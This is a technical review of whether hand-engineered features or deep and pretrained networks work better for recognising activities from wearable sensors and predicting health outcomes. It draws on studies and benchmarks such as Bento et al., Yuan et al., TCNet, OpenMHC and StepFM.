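Human activity recognition identifies what someone is doing from motion sensors in a phone, a watch or a unit strapped to the body. The sensors usually include an accelerometer and often a gyroscope, which measures rotation. Most activity datasets record which person and device produced each window of data and where the sensor was placed. Researchers can therefore test a classifier on new people, new devices or a new dataset, which the mixed archives seldom allow.

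### What researchers expected of deep networks

In the mid-2010s, most activity recognition systems still computed statistics from each window of sensor data and passed them to a simple classifier. Hammerla, Halloran and Plötz (2016), in *Deep, Convolutional, and Recurrent Models for Human Activity Recognition using Wearables*, expected deep networks to replace these hand-engineered features. They argued that the features lack the firm physiological basis of those used in speech recognition. But they were dissatisfied with the evidence for deep networks, because researchers usually reported the best network's score and seldom said how many others they had tried.

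They therefore trained more than 4,000 networks with randomly drawn settings on three datasets. Opportunity covers four people making kitchen gestures such as opening a drawer, PAMAP2 covers nine people doing household and exercise activities, and Daphnet covers ten people with Parkinson's disease, whose gait sometimes freezes. On Opportunity the best network, an LSTM that reads the data both forwards and backwards, reached a macro-F1 of 74.5 out of 100, four points above the best earlier result. Typical networks did much worse. The median fully connected network scored only about 22 on the same dataset, and the best scored 57.5. Convolutional networks were more dependable, with a median of 86.6 and a best score of 93.7 on PAMAP2, although about a fifth of the settings produced a network that did not work at all.

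The study included no classifier trained on hand-engineered features, so it could not show that networks were better. It also tested on very few people. PAMAP2 and Daphnet each had one test person, and the two in Opportunity had also contributed recordings to the training set.

Li, Shirahama and colleagues (2018) compared hand-engineered and learned features in *Comparison of Feature Learning Methods for Human Activity Recognition Using Wearable Sensors*. They computed 18 features per channel, trained several kinds of networks to learn features, and gave each set of features to the same linear classifier. On Opportunity, which has 107 channels, the hand-engineered features reached a macro-F1 of 63.8, and a network combining convolution with an LSTM reached 70.9. On UniMiB-SHAR, which covers 17 kinds of everyday movements and falls by 30 people carrying a phone in a trouser pocket, the hand-engineered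 features reached 13.8 and the best network reached 64.7. They concluded that learned features were superior.

The 13.8 probably reflects weaknesses in that feature pipeline more than in hand-engineered features generally. The pipeline's accuracy was 32%, whereas earlier researchers reached 54.7% by giving the raw samples straight to a classifier. Each window in UniMiB-SHAR is centred on a peak in acceleration, so the classes differ largely in the shape of the peak, which a mean or a percentile describes badly. The phone's three channels also gave the linear classifier only 54 features. A codebook, which clusters short pieces of signal and counts how often a window contains something like each cluster, scored 63.2 without a neural network.

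The gap on Opportunity is more believable, but it depended on the window length and the network. When the windows were lengthened from two seconds to three, the hand-engineered features' score rose to 64.9, while that of a purely convolutional network fell from 65.3 to 63.4. All four people appeared in both the training and test sets, so this part of the study could not test performance on new people.

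### The same unseen people for both approaches

Pebrianto's October 2026 comparison does test this, using the same five grouped folds for every method on two phone datasets, UCI-HAR (30 people, six activities) and KU-HAR (89 people, 18 activities, including push-ups, walking backwards and table tennis). Four classifiers received 17 features per channel, and four networks received the raw windows. The table gives the mean macro-F1 over the folds, out of 100.

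| Method | Input | UCI-HAR | KU-HAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Features | 92.5 | 81.0 |
| Random forest | Features | 91.0 | 83.6 |
| Support vector machine | Features | 92.2 | 84.7 |
| LightGBM | Features | 92.9 | 85.7 |
| Convolutional network | Raw signal | 93.4 | 77.7 |
| LSTM with attention | Raw signal | 93.2 | 78.8 |
| Convolution and LSTM | Raw signal | 93.6 | 82.8 |
| Deeper convolution and LSTM with attention | Raw signal | 93.5 | 80.1 |

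On UCI-HAR the networks are ahead, but the best one beats LightGBM by only 0.7 points, which is less than the two to four points by which each method's score varies from fold to fold. On KU-HAR LightGBM beats the best network by 2.9 points, and three of the four feature classifiers beat all the networks.

The scores on KU-HAR have standard deviations of more than ten points, mostly because of one participant, who contributed about 1,900 windows, while the median participant contributed 180. In the fold that tested on this person, every method scored between 53 and 64, compared with 79 to 91 in the other folds. Because all the methods did worse in this fold, the large standard deviations are little help in judging whether LightGBM's lead is real. Comparing the methods fold by fold would be more informative, although five folds and one random seed would still be weak evidence.

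The split affected the scores more than the method did. On KU-HAR, Pebrianto's deepest network scored 89.4 with a random split and 80.1 with a grouped split. This 9.3-point difference is about three times the gap between LightGBM and the best network. LightGBM scored 85.7 with the grouped split, so a reader who compared that with the network's random-split score from a separate paper would wrongly conclude that the network was better.

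The result on KU-HAR also depends on the sensors. With the accelerometer alone, LightGBM and the deepest network were practically tied, at 78.7 and 78.8. Adding the gyroscope raised LightGBM's score by seven points and the network's by 1.3. On UCI-HAR, with the accelerometer alone, the same network scored 93.0 and the best feature classifier 90.6. The feature classifiers benefited more from the gyroscope on both datasets, so a comparison on a device without one would have been more favourable to the networks.

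Pebrianto tuned none of the models, which probably hurt the networks more than the trees. The gap Hammerla and colleagues found between their best and median networks shows how much settings can matter. But 17 simple features is a short list, and LightGBM recognised only about 40% of the windows in which people climbed or descended stairs.

### Further and further from the training data

The new people in these folds still carried the same kind of phone and followed the same instructions as the people in the training set. Bento, Rebelo and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Handcrafted Features and Deep Neural Representations for Domain Generalization*, made the test harder in steps. They used five public datasets covering 63 people, recorded with different devices on different parts of the body, from the ankle to the head. To make the datasets compatible, they kept only the accelerometer data,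 resampled it to 50 Hz, cut it into five-second windows, and merged the labels into walking, running, sitting, standing and stairs. They also added a fourth channel, the magnitude of the acceleration √(x² + y² + z²), which does not change when the device is turned.

Bento and colleagues used the TSFEL library to compute 192 features per window, then trained two classifiers on them: logistic regression and a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. They compared these with three end-to-end models: two plain convolutional networks and a ResNet (a deeper network in which each block adds its output to its input). They also built a hybrid version of each end-to-end model, which joins the 192 features to the model's learned features just before the final layers.

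They then tested every model in four settings:

- **Random split**: 30% of the windows in each dataset, chosen at random.
- **New people**: about 30% of the people in each dataset.
- **New dataset, four to train on**: people from one dataset, after training on the other four.
- **New dataset, one to train on**: people from one dataset, after training on a single other dataset.

The same people served as the test set in the last three settings, so a drop from one to the next comes from the training data.

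#### Measuring the distance

Bento and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance to check that these settings get further from the training data. This distance is the least work needed to move one set of values onto another. For a single feature and two samples of equal size, it can be calculated by sorting both samples, pairing the values in order and averaging the absolute differences. For example, if the standard deviation of the acceleration is 2.0, 2.2 and 2.6 in three training windows and 2.3, 2.5 and 2.9 in three test windows, each pair differs by 0.3, so the distance is 0.3.

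This number means little alone, because it depends on the feature's units and on how much the training data vary anyway. The researchers therefore divided it by the distance between two random samples of the training data:

distance ratio = W(train₁, test) / W(train₂, train₃)

If two training samples in the example were 0.1 apart, the ratio would be 3. A ratio near 1 means that the test data differ from the training data about as much as the training data differ among themselves. The average ratios in the four settings were 1.02, 1.42, 2.27 and 3.31 for the hand-engineered features, and 1.06, 1.39, 1.95 and 5.71 for the learned features of one of the convolutional networks. Both sets of features ranked the settings in the same order. The last value varied widely between datasets, with a standard deviation of about 5.

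#### What happened to the scores

| Model | Random split | New people | New dataset, four to train on | New dataset, one to train on | Average of the last three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features + logistic regression | 90.5 | 87.1 | 71.9 | 51.0 | 70.0 |
| Features + neural classifier | 92.9 | 87.1 | 70.1 | 51.5 | 69.6 |
| Simple convolutional network | 92.1 | 79.7 | 63.7 | 45.2 | 62.9 |
| Larger convolutional network | 92.1 | 80.8 | 66.9 | 48.3 | 65.3 |
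| ResNet | 92.5 | 81.2 | 67.2 | 46.6 | 65.0 |
| Hybrid of the simple network | 93.6 | 85.1 | 66.6 | 47.9 | 66.5 |
| Hybrid of the larger network | 93.5 | 85.3 | 67.7 | 47.8 | 67.0 |
| Hybrid of the ResNet | 93.8 | 84.7 | 67.9 | 47.7 | 66.8 |

These are F1 scores averaged over the five datasets. With a random split, the networks' advantage over logistic regression on the features seems to come from a more flexible classifier rather than from better features. Logistic regression scores lowest, but the small neural classifier reaches 92.9 with the same 192 feature values, and none of the end-to-end models exceeds 92.5.

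On new people, logistic regression loses 3.5 points and the end-to-end models lose 11 to 12. The random split therefore inflated the networks' scores more than the features' scores here. Neither Saeb and colleagues nor Pebrianto made this comparison. On a new dataset, all the scores fall much further. With four datasets to train on, logistic regression still leads the best network by nearly five points. With only one, every model scores between 45 and 52 on a task with five activities. The features lead by about three points, but this has no practical value because all the classifiers are wrong too often to be usable.

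The hybrids score highest with the random split and come close to the hand-engineered features on new people. Adding those features to the larger network raised its score by 4.5 points on new people, by less than one point on a new dataset when it trained on four datasets, and not at all when it trained on only one. A plausible reason is that both kinds of features work well on the training data, so training doesn't discourage the final layers from relying on the learned ones, even if those are the first to fail elsewhere.

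Bento and colleagues suggest that hand-engineered features hold up better because experts chose them using knowledge that applies across datasets, while networks pick up accidental regularities. The experiment is consistent with this explanation but doesn't test it. The training procedure may also have contributed to the networks' weaker results. Bento and colleagues stopped training according to the loss on a random tenth of the training windows, which favours models that work on people already in the training data. They also averaged each model's results over nine combinations of learning rate and batch size, and the networks were more sensitive to those settings than the models using hand-engineered features. All the networks started from random weights, so the comparison doesn't show what pretraining could add.

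### Pretraining on unlabelled movement

Movement data is especially laborious to label, because someone usually has to annotate a video of the person wearing the sensor. Unlabelled recordings are easier to collect, since researchers can post watches to thousands of volunteers. *Past, Present, and Future of Sensor-Based Human Activity Recognition Using Wearables* (2024) describes a shift in the field from building deeper networks for small labelled datasets towards pretraining on unlabelled recordings.

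Yuan, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Self-supervised Learning for Human Activity Recognition*, trained a network of about ten million weights on data from the UK Biobank, a large British health study in which more than 100,000 people wore a wrist accelerometer for a week. They altered ten-second windows of the data in three ways: playing them backwards, cutting them into four pieces and shuffling the pieces, and stretching some parts while squeezing others. They trained the network to detect each alteration, which requires learning what normal movement looks like.

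The backwards task trains the network to detect the direction of time, which Pebrianto's 17 accelerometer features don't capture. By itself, it was the least useful of the three tasks for large datasets. After pretraining on 1,000 people and fine-tuning on the Rowlands dataset, the network scored 56.5 with the backwards task alone and 78.3 with the shuffling task alone. Windows in which the person barely moves look the same backwards, and the network learned nothing from the backwards task until the researchers sampled windows in proportion to their standard deviation, so that its training data included more movement.

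They then fine-tuned the network on seven labelled wrist datasets, always testing on new people. The random forest in the table uses well-established hand-engineered features. Scores are F1 out of 100.

| Dataset | People | Labelled windows | Random forest on features | Network from scratch | Pretrained, convolutions frozen | Pretrained, all layers fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-24 | 152 | 573,000 | 69.4 | 70.8 | 72.3 | 72.6 |
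| Rowlands | 55 | 36,000 | 70.0 | 69.6 | 72.4 | 79.6 |
| WISDM | 46 | 28,000 | 71.1 | 68.4 | 75.9 | 81.0 |
| RealWorld | 14 | 12,000 | 73.1 | 70.5 | 76.4 | 79.2 |
| Opportunity | 4 | 3,900 | 41.6 | 38.3 | 57.0 | 59.5 |
| PAMAP2 | 8 | 2,900 | 75.3 | 60.5 | 72.5 | 78.9 |
| ADL | 7 | 600 | 76.4 | 41.4 | 64.5 | 82.9 |

Without pretraining, the features beat the network on six of the seven datasets. The network leads only on Capture-24, by far the largest, where it is 1.4 points ahead. On ADL, which has only 600 windows, it is 35 points behind the forest. This matches the reasoning about bias and variance.

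After pretraining and full fine-tuning, the same network beats the forest on all seven datasets, with a median relative gain of 8.5%. This is good evidence that learned features can do better on small datasets, provided that the network first learns from other data. The amount of unlabelled data also mattered. When Yuan and colleagues pretrained on the smaller Capture-24 dataset instead, without using its labels, the fine-tuned network beat the forest on four of the other six datasets and lost on PAMAP2 and ADL.

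Fine-tuning was essential on the two smallest datasets. With its convolutional layers frozen, the pretrained network scored below the forest on PAMAP2 and 12 points below it on ADL. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Feature Anchors for Time-Series Sensor-Based Human Activity Recognition* when they froze this network and trained a random forest on its output. That forest reached a macro-F1 of 89.0 on UCI-HAR and 88.0 on PAMAP2, while one trained on hand-engineered features reached 92.6 and 89.4. When they replaced the forest with a small neural classifier, the pretrained network matched the hand-engineered features on UCI-HAR but not on PAMAP2, where it did slightly worse than a network with random weights.

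These datasets are also less like the pretraining data. UCI-HAR comes from a phone worn at the waist, and the PAMAP2 version that Yao and colleagues used has 36 channels from three parts of the body, with windows of about 2.6 seconds instead of ten. Their result shows that the frozen features of a network pretrained on one wrist sensor cannot safely replace a feature library on other sensors. It does not contradict the gains Yuan and colleagues found, because Yao and colleagues did not fine-tune the network's own weights.

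Yuan and colleagues describe their results as generalising across datasets and devices, which is true in the sense that a single pretrained network helped on seven datasets from five brands of device. But the network received labelled examples from each dataset before the test, so the people in the test were new to it while the device, body position and list of activities were familiar. Bento and colleagues saw every score fall sharply on a different and harder problem, where the classifier has no labels from the new dataset.

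### Training networks for unfamiliar datasets and positions

Researchers call this harder problem domain generalisation. The classifier trains on several datasets or body positions and then has to work on one that was not in its training data. Many training methods address this problem, for example by penalising learned features whose averages differ between datasets, or by giving more weight to the dataset with the highest error. Bento and colleagues used none of these methods, which might have put their networks at an unfair disadvantage.

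Napoli and Borin (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, ran more than 410,000 experiments to measure how much such methods help. They crossed four networks with 13 training objectives, five ways to set the starting weights and four versions of the architecture. The baseline was plain training, which minimises the average error over all the training data. In one test they held out each of six phone datasets in turn. In the other they held out one of four positions (shin, thigh, waist or upper arm) and kept the people, the phone and the procedure the same.

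Plain training averaged about 67.6% accuracy on a new dataset, and the best combination reached 70.5%. On a new position, plain training averaged 47.6% and the best combination reached 52.5%. Changing only the training objective never improved significantly on plain training. The most useful single change, an architecture that builds new filters for each window by mixing several learned templates, gained only 1.4 points on new datasets. The accuracies reported for the best combinations are probably somewhat too high, because Napoli and Borin ranked the combinations by accuracy on the held-out data. They did choose each combination's settings without looking at those data.

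These gains might not have changed Bento and colleagues' result. With four datasets to train on, hand-engineered features beat the best network on a new dataset by nearly five points, while Napoli and Borin's best combination gained three. However, the two studies use different datasets, activities and scores. Napoli and Borin also did not test a classifier on hand-engineered features, so their experiments don't show whether one would have done better than 70.5%.

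Changing the sensor's position on the body made recordings differ more than changing the dataset did. To measure the distance between two sets of recordings, Napoli and Borin trained logistic regression to tell which set a window came from. If it is right with probability a, the score is 2a − 1, so 0 means it does no better than chance and 1 means it is always right. Changing only the position gave an average score of 0.91, while changing the dataset but keeping roughly the same position gave 0.78. This may help to explain why models trained on a single dataset and tested on another did badly in the study by Bento and colleagues, since the datasets in that study covered different mixtures of body parts.

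Imperfect choices of when to stop training also reduced performance. The researchers saved each network every 100 steps and kept the version that did best on validation data from the training datasets. They later checked which saved version did best on the held-out data. When they combined a new objective, new starting weights and a new architecture, the version chosen on validation data gained 2.3 points over plain training on new datasets, while the best saved version would have gained 4.3. For new positions, the gains were 2.0 and 7.6 points. Networks that generalise better therefore appear during training, but no one has a reliable way to recognise them without labels from the new setting. Logistic regression on fixed features largely avoids this problem because its result depends much less on when training stops.

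### Features that a network adjusts

Bento and colleagues' hybrids combined hand-engineered and learned features in their last layers. In TCNet, Yao and colleagues instead use a network to adjust the hand-engineered features, which they call anchors.

TCNet first computes seven families of features from short blocks of the window: energy in frequency bands, other spectral quantities, basic statistics, the shape of the distribution, the rate of zero crossings and similar events, quantiles, and autocorrelation (how closely the signal resembles a delayed copy of itself). A few parts, such as the frequency bands, have settings that training can change. Meanwhile, two small network branches process the raw window, one over time and one over frequencies. From their output the model calculates a scale s, a shift b and a gate λ between 0 and 1 for each family on each channel, and changes every feature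 z in the family to

(1 − λ) · z + λ · (z · (1 + s) + b).

Suppose a channel crosses zero 4 times a second, and the network outputs s = −0.25, b = 0.2 and λ = 0.5. The fully adjusted value would be 4 × 0.75 + 0.2 = 3.2, and the gate λ moves the rate halfway from 4 to that value, giving 3.6. Fixed limits keep s and b small, and training penalises large changes, so the result can still be read as a crossing rate. The model makes several adjusted copies of the features, keeps the originals, and learns how much weight to give each.

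Yao and colleagues motivate this with tests showing that fixed features can be unstable. Mild noise changed some features by more than 20%, and turning the sensor by less than ten degrees changed some by more than 12%. A fixed formula therefore does not guarantee a stable value, which is a reason to be cautious about the explanation Bento and colleagues gave for their result.

To make the comparison fair, the researchers trained a random forest on the same families of features, without adjustment. The table compares the random forest with 14 end-to-end networks and TCNet, using macro-F1 out of 100.

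| Dataset | People in the test set | Random forest on features | Best of the 14 networks | Networks that beat the forest | TCNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USC-HAD | 2 | 57.6 | 59.0 | 1 | 70.2 |
| UCI-HAR | 7 | 92.6 | 95.5 | 5 | 97.7 |
| Daphnet | 3 | 76.9 | 80.3 | 1 | 85.1 |
| MHealth | 3 | 89.6 | 93.4 | 8 | 93.9 |
| PAMAP2 | 1 | 89.4 | 91.8 | 4 | 94.5 |

On every dataset at least one network beat the forest, but four different networks took the five first places, and no one could have known in advance which to choose. The forest, with 300 trees and no tuning for any dataset, averaged 81.2 over the five datasets, while the best single network, a standard transformer, averaged 79.1. TCNet, a hybrid, averaged 88.3 with about a million weights. Its closest competitor, rTsfNet, is also a hybrid, which rotates the signals before computing hand-engineered features. It averaged 83.0 with 20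 times as many weights as TCNet.

The small number of test people is a reason for caution. The 94.5 on PAMAP2 comes from one person, and the half-point lead on MHealth comes from three. Yao and colleagues describe the Daphnet split as fully grouped, but two of its three test patients also contributed other recordings to the training set. Yao and colleagues also chose TCNet's learning rate separately for each dataset. The 11-point lead over the best network on USC-HAD is large enough to be interesting despite these problems, but it comes from only two people.

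An experiment on UCI-HAR that removed parts of the model shows more clearly what the adjustment adds. With both network branches but no adjustment, TCNet scored 89.3, which is 8.3 points below the full model and three points below the plain random forest. Averaging the predictions of the forest and the two branches also did worse than the forest alone. Combining features with a network therefore does not guarantee an improvement, and how they are combined matters a great deal.

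Another experiment suggests why networks might need hand-engineered features. Yao and colleagues trained TimesNet, one of the 14 networks, on activity labels, froze it, and fitted a linear model to predict the hand-engineered features from its learned ones. They measured the fit with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average, and negative for worse ones. R² was 0.22 for basic statistics and −0.09 for autocorrelation. For frequency-band energies it was 0.48, compared with 0.93 in a copy of the network with random weights. Training had therefore made that information harder to recover, presumably because it preserved only what helped to separate the training classes. Spectral features and basic statistics made up nearly 60% of what the random forest relied on, so the trained network's features lacked information useful for the task, at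 least in a form that a linear classifier could use.

It is much less certain that adjusted features still help on a new dataset. Yao and colleagues pretrained a small version of TCNet, with about 140,000 weights, on one dataset's unlabelled training windows, then trained a random forest on its frozen output. When pretraining and testing used the same dataset, this beat the unadjusted features by about one point on both UCI-HAR and PAMAP2. When TCNet was pretrained on PAMAP2 and tested on UCI-HAR, it scored 90.4, two points below the unadjusted features. In the other direction, the two tied at about 89.4. In both transfer tests, the forest was still trained on labelled examples from the dataset it was tested on. No one has yet tried TCNet on Bento and colleagues' harder tests, which provide no labels from the new dataset.

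## Months of phone and watch data: predicting health and habits

An activity classifier labels a few seconds of movement, but a model that predicts blood pressure or mood from a phone and a watch may have months of recordings and only one label per person. A week of minute-by-minute data on 19 channels contains 191,520 numbers, yet there are only as many labelled examples as people. Given the trade-off between bias and variance, hand-engineered features should do well here unless a network can first learn from unlabelled days.

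*OpenMHC* (Schuetz, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a public test of this. Its data come from My Heart Counts, a study that Stanford University has run through an iPhone app since 2015. The data cover 11,894 people and include steps, distance, floors climbed, heart rate, energy use, sleep and ten kinds of workout. The median participant contributed eight days of data, but 13% contributed at least a year.

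The phone has already turned its motion signal into step counts, and the watch has turned its optical signal into a heart rate. Even a neural network therefore starts from quantities that experts designed, but whether an expert or a network should summarise them over weeks and months is an open question.

Gaps in the data are also hard to interpret because Apple's health software does not record whether someone was wearing the device, so an hour with zero steps could mean a nap or a phone left on a table. Schuetz and colleagues assumed nobody was wearing the device whenever all seven continuous channels were zero or empty for more than 30 minutes. They kept only days with at least 12 hours of wear and dropped a few with suspiciously constant readings. That left about 40% of the days, from 5,941 people.

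### What experts compute

The team computed 495 hand-engineered features per person from the minute-level data and trained gradient-boosted trees (XGBoost) on them. The features fall into three groups:

- **Daily descriptors (177):** step totals, resting and night-time heart rate, minutes at each intensity of activity, sleep duration and timing, and measures of daily rhythm. Each becomes a median and a spread over all of the person's days.
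- **Day-to-day dynamics (266):** how much daily totals vary, how far one day predicts the next, and how closely two totals move together on the same day or up to two days apart.
- **Curve features (52):** summaries of the person's average 24-hour profile.

One of the rhythm measures is relative amplitude. It compares M10, the average activity in the ten most active hours of the day, with L5, the average in the five least active:

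relative amplitude = (M10 − L5) / (M10 + L5).

Someone who averages 600 steps an hour in the active stretch and 5 in the quiet one scores 0.98, while a restless sleeper with 400 and 80 scores 0.67. For heart rate, the curve features include a fitted daily wave, M + A cos(2π(t − φ)/24), where t is the hour of the day, M the average level, A the height of the peak above that average and φ the time of the peak.

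### How a network learns from incomplete days

*LSM-2* (Xu, Narayanswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's foundation model for this kind of data, a masked autoencoder. The model cuts each of 26 signals into ten-minute patches, 3,744 a day in total, and hides some of them. An encoder network processes the visible patches, and a smaller decoder network fills in the hidden ones. Training reduces the squared difference between the filled-in and true values, so no one needs to label the data. To fill in a hidden heart rate next to a visible burst of steps, the model has to learn that walking raises the heart rate.

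However, real days already have gaps. In Google's data from 60,440 people, no day was complete, and the average day lacked 49% of its values. An earlier version of the model filled these gaps with estimates before training, so it partly learned to reproduce the estimates. LSM-2 instead treats a real gap like a hidden patch and measures its error only where the true value is known. It hides either scattered patches, all signals at certain times (as when a watch is off), or certain signals all day (as when a sensor is off).

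Google has not released the trained model, so Schuetz and colleagues wrote their own version and pretrained it on 666,175 unlabelled days. They averaged the encoder's output over each person's days, compressed the average to 50 numbers and fitted a linear model to them (a linear probe).

They did the same for Apple's wearable behaviour model, which Erturk, Kamran and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond Sensor Data*. The model takes a week of hourly data and learns to give similar outputs for data from the same person and dissimilar outputs for data from different people, rather than learning to fill in gaps.

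### One score for 32 outcomes

The benchmark has 32 outcomes in five domains: demographics (2), medical conditions and risk (12), vitals and blood markers (8), mental well-being (5), and sleep and lifestyle (5). A grouped split assigns 60% of the people to training, 10% to validation and 30% to testing.

The outcomes need different metrics. For numbers and ordered categories, the researchers used correlations between predicted and true values. For yes-or-no outcomes they used AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against recall, which for a useless classifier is about the share of positive cases. To combine these, they turned each metric into an error, E = 1 − metric, and compared it with the error of a reference model:

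skill score = 1 − (E₁/R₁ × E₂/R₂ × … × Eₙ/Rₙ)^(1/n)

where Eᵢ is the model's error on outcome i and Rᵢ the reference's. The reference is a linear model on the mean and standard deviation of each channel, plus the person's age, sex and body mass index (BMI).

XGBoost's skill score on the two demographic outcomes, age and sex, is about 0.47, or 47%. For age, its correlation was 0.587 and the reference's was 0.284. Subtracting each from 1 gives errors of 0.413 and 0.716, a ratio of 0.577. For sex, its AUPRC was 0.940 and the reference's was 0.876, so the errors are 0.060 and 0.124, a ratio of 0.484. The geometric mean of the two ratios is 0.53, and subtracting it from 1 gives the skill score.

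The overall score is the plain average of the five domains, so age and sex together count as much as all 12 medical outcomes. Gains on rare conditions also add little to the score. Doubling an AUPRC from 0.03 to 0.06 only lowers the error (1 − AUPRC) from 0.97 to 0.94, a skill of 3%.

### Which methods did best

The table gives skill scores in percent. The 95% intervals come from resampling the test participants 1,000 times.

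| Method | Input | Overall (95% interval) | Demographics | Medical | Vitals | Mental | Sleep, lifestyle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSM-2, reimplemented | Minutes | +16.5 (14.1 to 18.8) | +41.1 | −1.3 | +27.0 | +1.6 | +14.0 |
| XGBoost on 495 features | Minutes | +12.3 (9.8 to 14.6) | +47.1 | −1.8 | +16.8 | −6.7 | +6.2 |
| MultiRocket (untrained filters) | Hours | +8.1 (5.6 to 10.4) | +27.7 | −4.8 | +9.2 | +1.6 | +6.9 |
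| Apple's model, reimplemented | Hours | +5.3 (3.4 to 7.0) | +23.8 | −2.6 | +8.8 | −2.6 | −0.7 |
| Supervised recurrent network | Hours | +3.6 (0.7 to 6.2) | +19.6 | −4.1 | +10.4 | −7.1 | −0.6 |
| Linear reference | Hours | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chronos-2 | Hours | −3.3 (−6.6 to −0.7) | +10.8 | −9.4 | −15.6 | −2.9 | +0.9 |

The pretrained network scores higher than the hand-engineered features, but their intervals overlap slightly. The intervals also reflect only who was in the test set, and retraining either model could change its score further. Among methods without pretraining, the features clearly beat the recurrent network trained on the labels alone, as expected with between 544 and 3,429 labelled people to train on.

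Much of XGBoost's score comes from predicting people's age and sex. Averaged over the other four domains, LSM-2 scored +10.3 and XGBoost +3.6. Much of LSM-2's lead on vitals comes from predicting body size. Its predictions of body weight had a correlation of 0.77 with the true values, compared with 0.66 for XGBoost. For LDL cholesterol, no method got above 0.11. Part of the result for weight may be circular, because Apple's estimate of energy use probably depends on the weight the user entered. Erturk and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their own data, where the algorithms that produce some of the inputs already use age and sex.

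The researchers fine-tuned Chronos-2, a general foundation model for time-series forecasting, to forecast these recordings. It predicted the next 24 hours better than the other methods they tested, but its features predicted health worse than means and standard deviations did. Forecasting a person's next day evidently doesn't require the same information as identifying how that person differs from others. Jain and colleagues' frozen forecasting networks were similarly weak at classification. Google's Gemini language models did worse still when prompted with summaries or images of a person's week, and their best configuration scored 10.3 points below the linear reference.

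### Why nothing beat the baseline on medical conditions

No method improved on the linear reference across the medical outcomes. Only that reference received age, sex and BMI, which predict many diseases. In predicting treatment for high blood pressure, which 27% of participants reported, the reference had an AUPRC of 0.578, compared with 0.504 for XGBoost and 0.451 for LSM-2.

The reference received these facts for every medical outcome except the Framingham score, an estimate of ten-year cardiovascular risk that doctors calculate partly from age and sex. On that score it did worse than XGBoost and LSM-2, with a correlation of 0.181 against 0.327 for both. This fits the idea that the reference wins on the other outcomes because it is given facts about the person, and that the other methods work partly by guessing the same facts from movement. Giving age, sex and BMI to every method would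 test this directly. It would also be closer to real use, since a clinic already has this information and needs to find out what the watch adds.

Sleep disorders are an exception. LSM-2 reached an AUPRC of 0.343, compared with 0.282 for XGBoost and 0.269 for the reference. Several other conditions are too rare to compare the models on. Only 0.7% of participants reported heart failure, or roughly eight people in the test set, and the interval for LSM-2's AUPRC runs from 0.01 to 0.36.

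### Minutes or hours

Only the two leading methods in the table received minute-level data. An hourly total of 3,000 steps could come from half an hour of brisk walking or an hour of light activity, which may indicate different things about a person's health.

To measure this effect, Schuetz and colleagues trained further versions of LSM-2 and compared them on 620 test participants who had at least one well-recorded week. The full version scored +24.5, XGBoost +19.4 and Apple's model +13.5. Pretraining LSM-2 only on the days that Apple's model can use lowered its score to +16.6, below XGBoost. Also reducing its input to hourly values lowered the score to +4.5, a larger drop than the one from restricting the pretraining data. These scores cover only this group, so the +4.5 is not comparable with the +12.3 in the table.

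Hourly data did not hurt all networks equally. Apple's model, which also uses hourly values, scored nine points above the hourly LSM-2 after pretraining on the same days. This agrees with Erturk and colleagues' own experiments, in which a masked autoencoder did poorly on hourly data. Training a network to fill in gaps may help only when the gaps contain some detail. The researchers did not repeat the test with hourly versions of the XGBoost features, so it is unclear how much those features depend on minute-level data.

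Wu, Zhu and Xu (2026), in *Physical activities enable scalable foundation modelling for broad-spectrum health prediction*, test resolution again, using only step counts. They pretrained StepFM, a foundation model with 3.4 million weights, on 141 million minutes of steps (14,000 person-weeks) from a US health survey. The main network learns to predict the next hourly total from earlier ones, while a small convolutional branch processes the minutes within each hour and adjusts the main network. Pretraining also makes StepFM match a set of hand-engineered activity statistics, so expert choices helped shape its learned features.

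Wu and colleagues then trained linear probes for 21 conditions, from diabetes to depression, using up to a week of steps per person. They compared the probes with logistic regression on 99 hand-engineered step features and with five earlier networks. The best of the five networks was NormWear, which learned from pulse, heart and other body signals.

| Method | Mean AUROC over 21 conditions |
|---|---|
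| Logistic regression on 99 features | 0.7065 |
| NormWear, best earlier foundation model | 0.7079 |
| StepFM, hourly totals only | 0.7095 |
| StepFM, with minutes added | 0.7282 |
| StepFM, with activity statistics as well | 0.7318 |

With hourly totals, StepFM performed about as well as logistic regression. Adding minute-level data accounts for about three-quarters of the full model's lead. The lead also depends on which network layer supplies the features. The second of the five layers gave the 0.7318, and the last gave 0.7135. The other four networks scored between 0.59 and 0.67, well below the hand-engineered features. The comparison doesn't include a model that uses only age, sex and BMI, so it leaves open the question that OpenMHC raised about medical conditions.

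StepFM also beat earlier networks on data from other devices and countries. For example, it averaged 0.684 on older US data from a waist-worn sensor, against 0.664 for NormWear. Wu and colleagues left the 99 features out of these tests. That comparison would have been useful because Bento and colleagues found that hand-engineered features held up best when the dataset changed. The OpenMHC results don't provide it either, because all OpenMHC data come through Apple's health software.

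### What Apple and Google found with their own models

The original models may perform better than these reimplementations. Schuetz and colleagues pretrained their copy of LSM-2 for about 45 hours on one graphics processor and their copy of Apple's model for about three hours. They had 83,889 suitable weeks of data for the Apple copy, while Apple had 15 million weeks, about 180 times as many, from 161,855 people. For 63% of the test predictions, the person had no week complete enough for the Apple copy, so the team used the linear reference's prediction instead, which pulled the copy's overall score towards zero.

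With the full data, Erturk and colleagues compared a linear probe on Apple's model with a baseline of weekly means and standard deviations plus age, sex and BMI. The model had the higher AUROC on 39 of 47 medical conditions and medications, but the median gain on those was only 0.017. It helped much more with states that change from week to week. AUROC rose from 0.632 with the baseline to 0.749 with the model for respiratory infections, and from 0.804 to 0.864 for pregnancy. The share of variance explained for sleep duration rose from 0.10 to 0.59.

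The sleep result shows how much the comparison depends on the baseline. Erturk and colleagues explain that one can infer sleep from hours without steps or exercise. A feature that counts those hours would be easy to write, but a weekly mean and standard deviation cannot express it. In OpenMHC, XGBoost with 495 features is a much stronger baseline, and it outperformed the copy of Apple's model.

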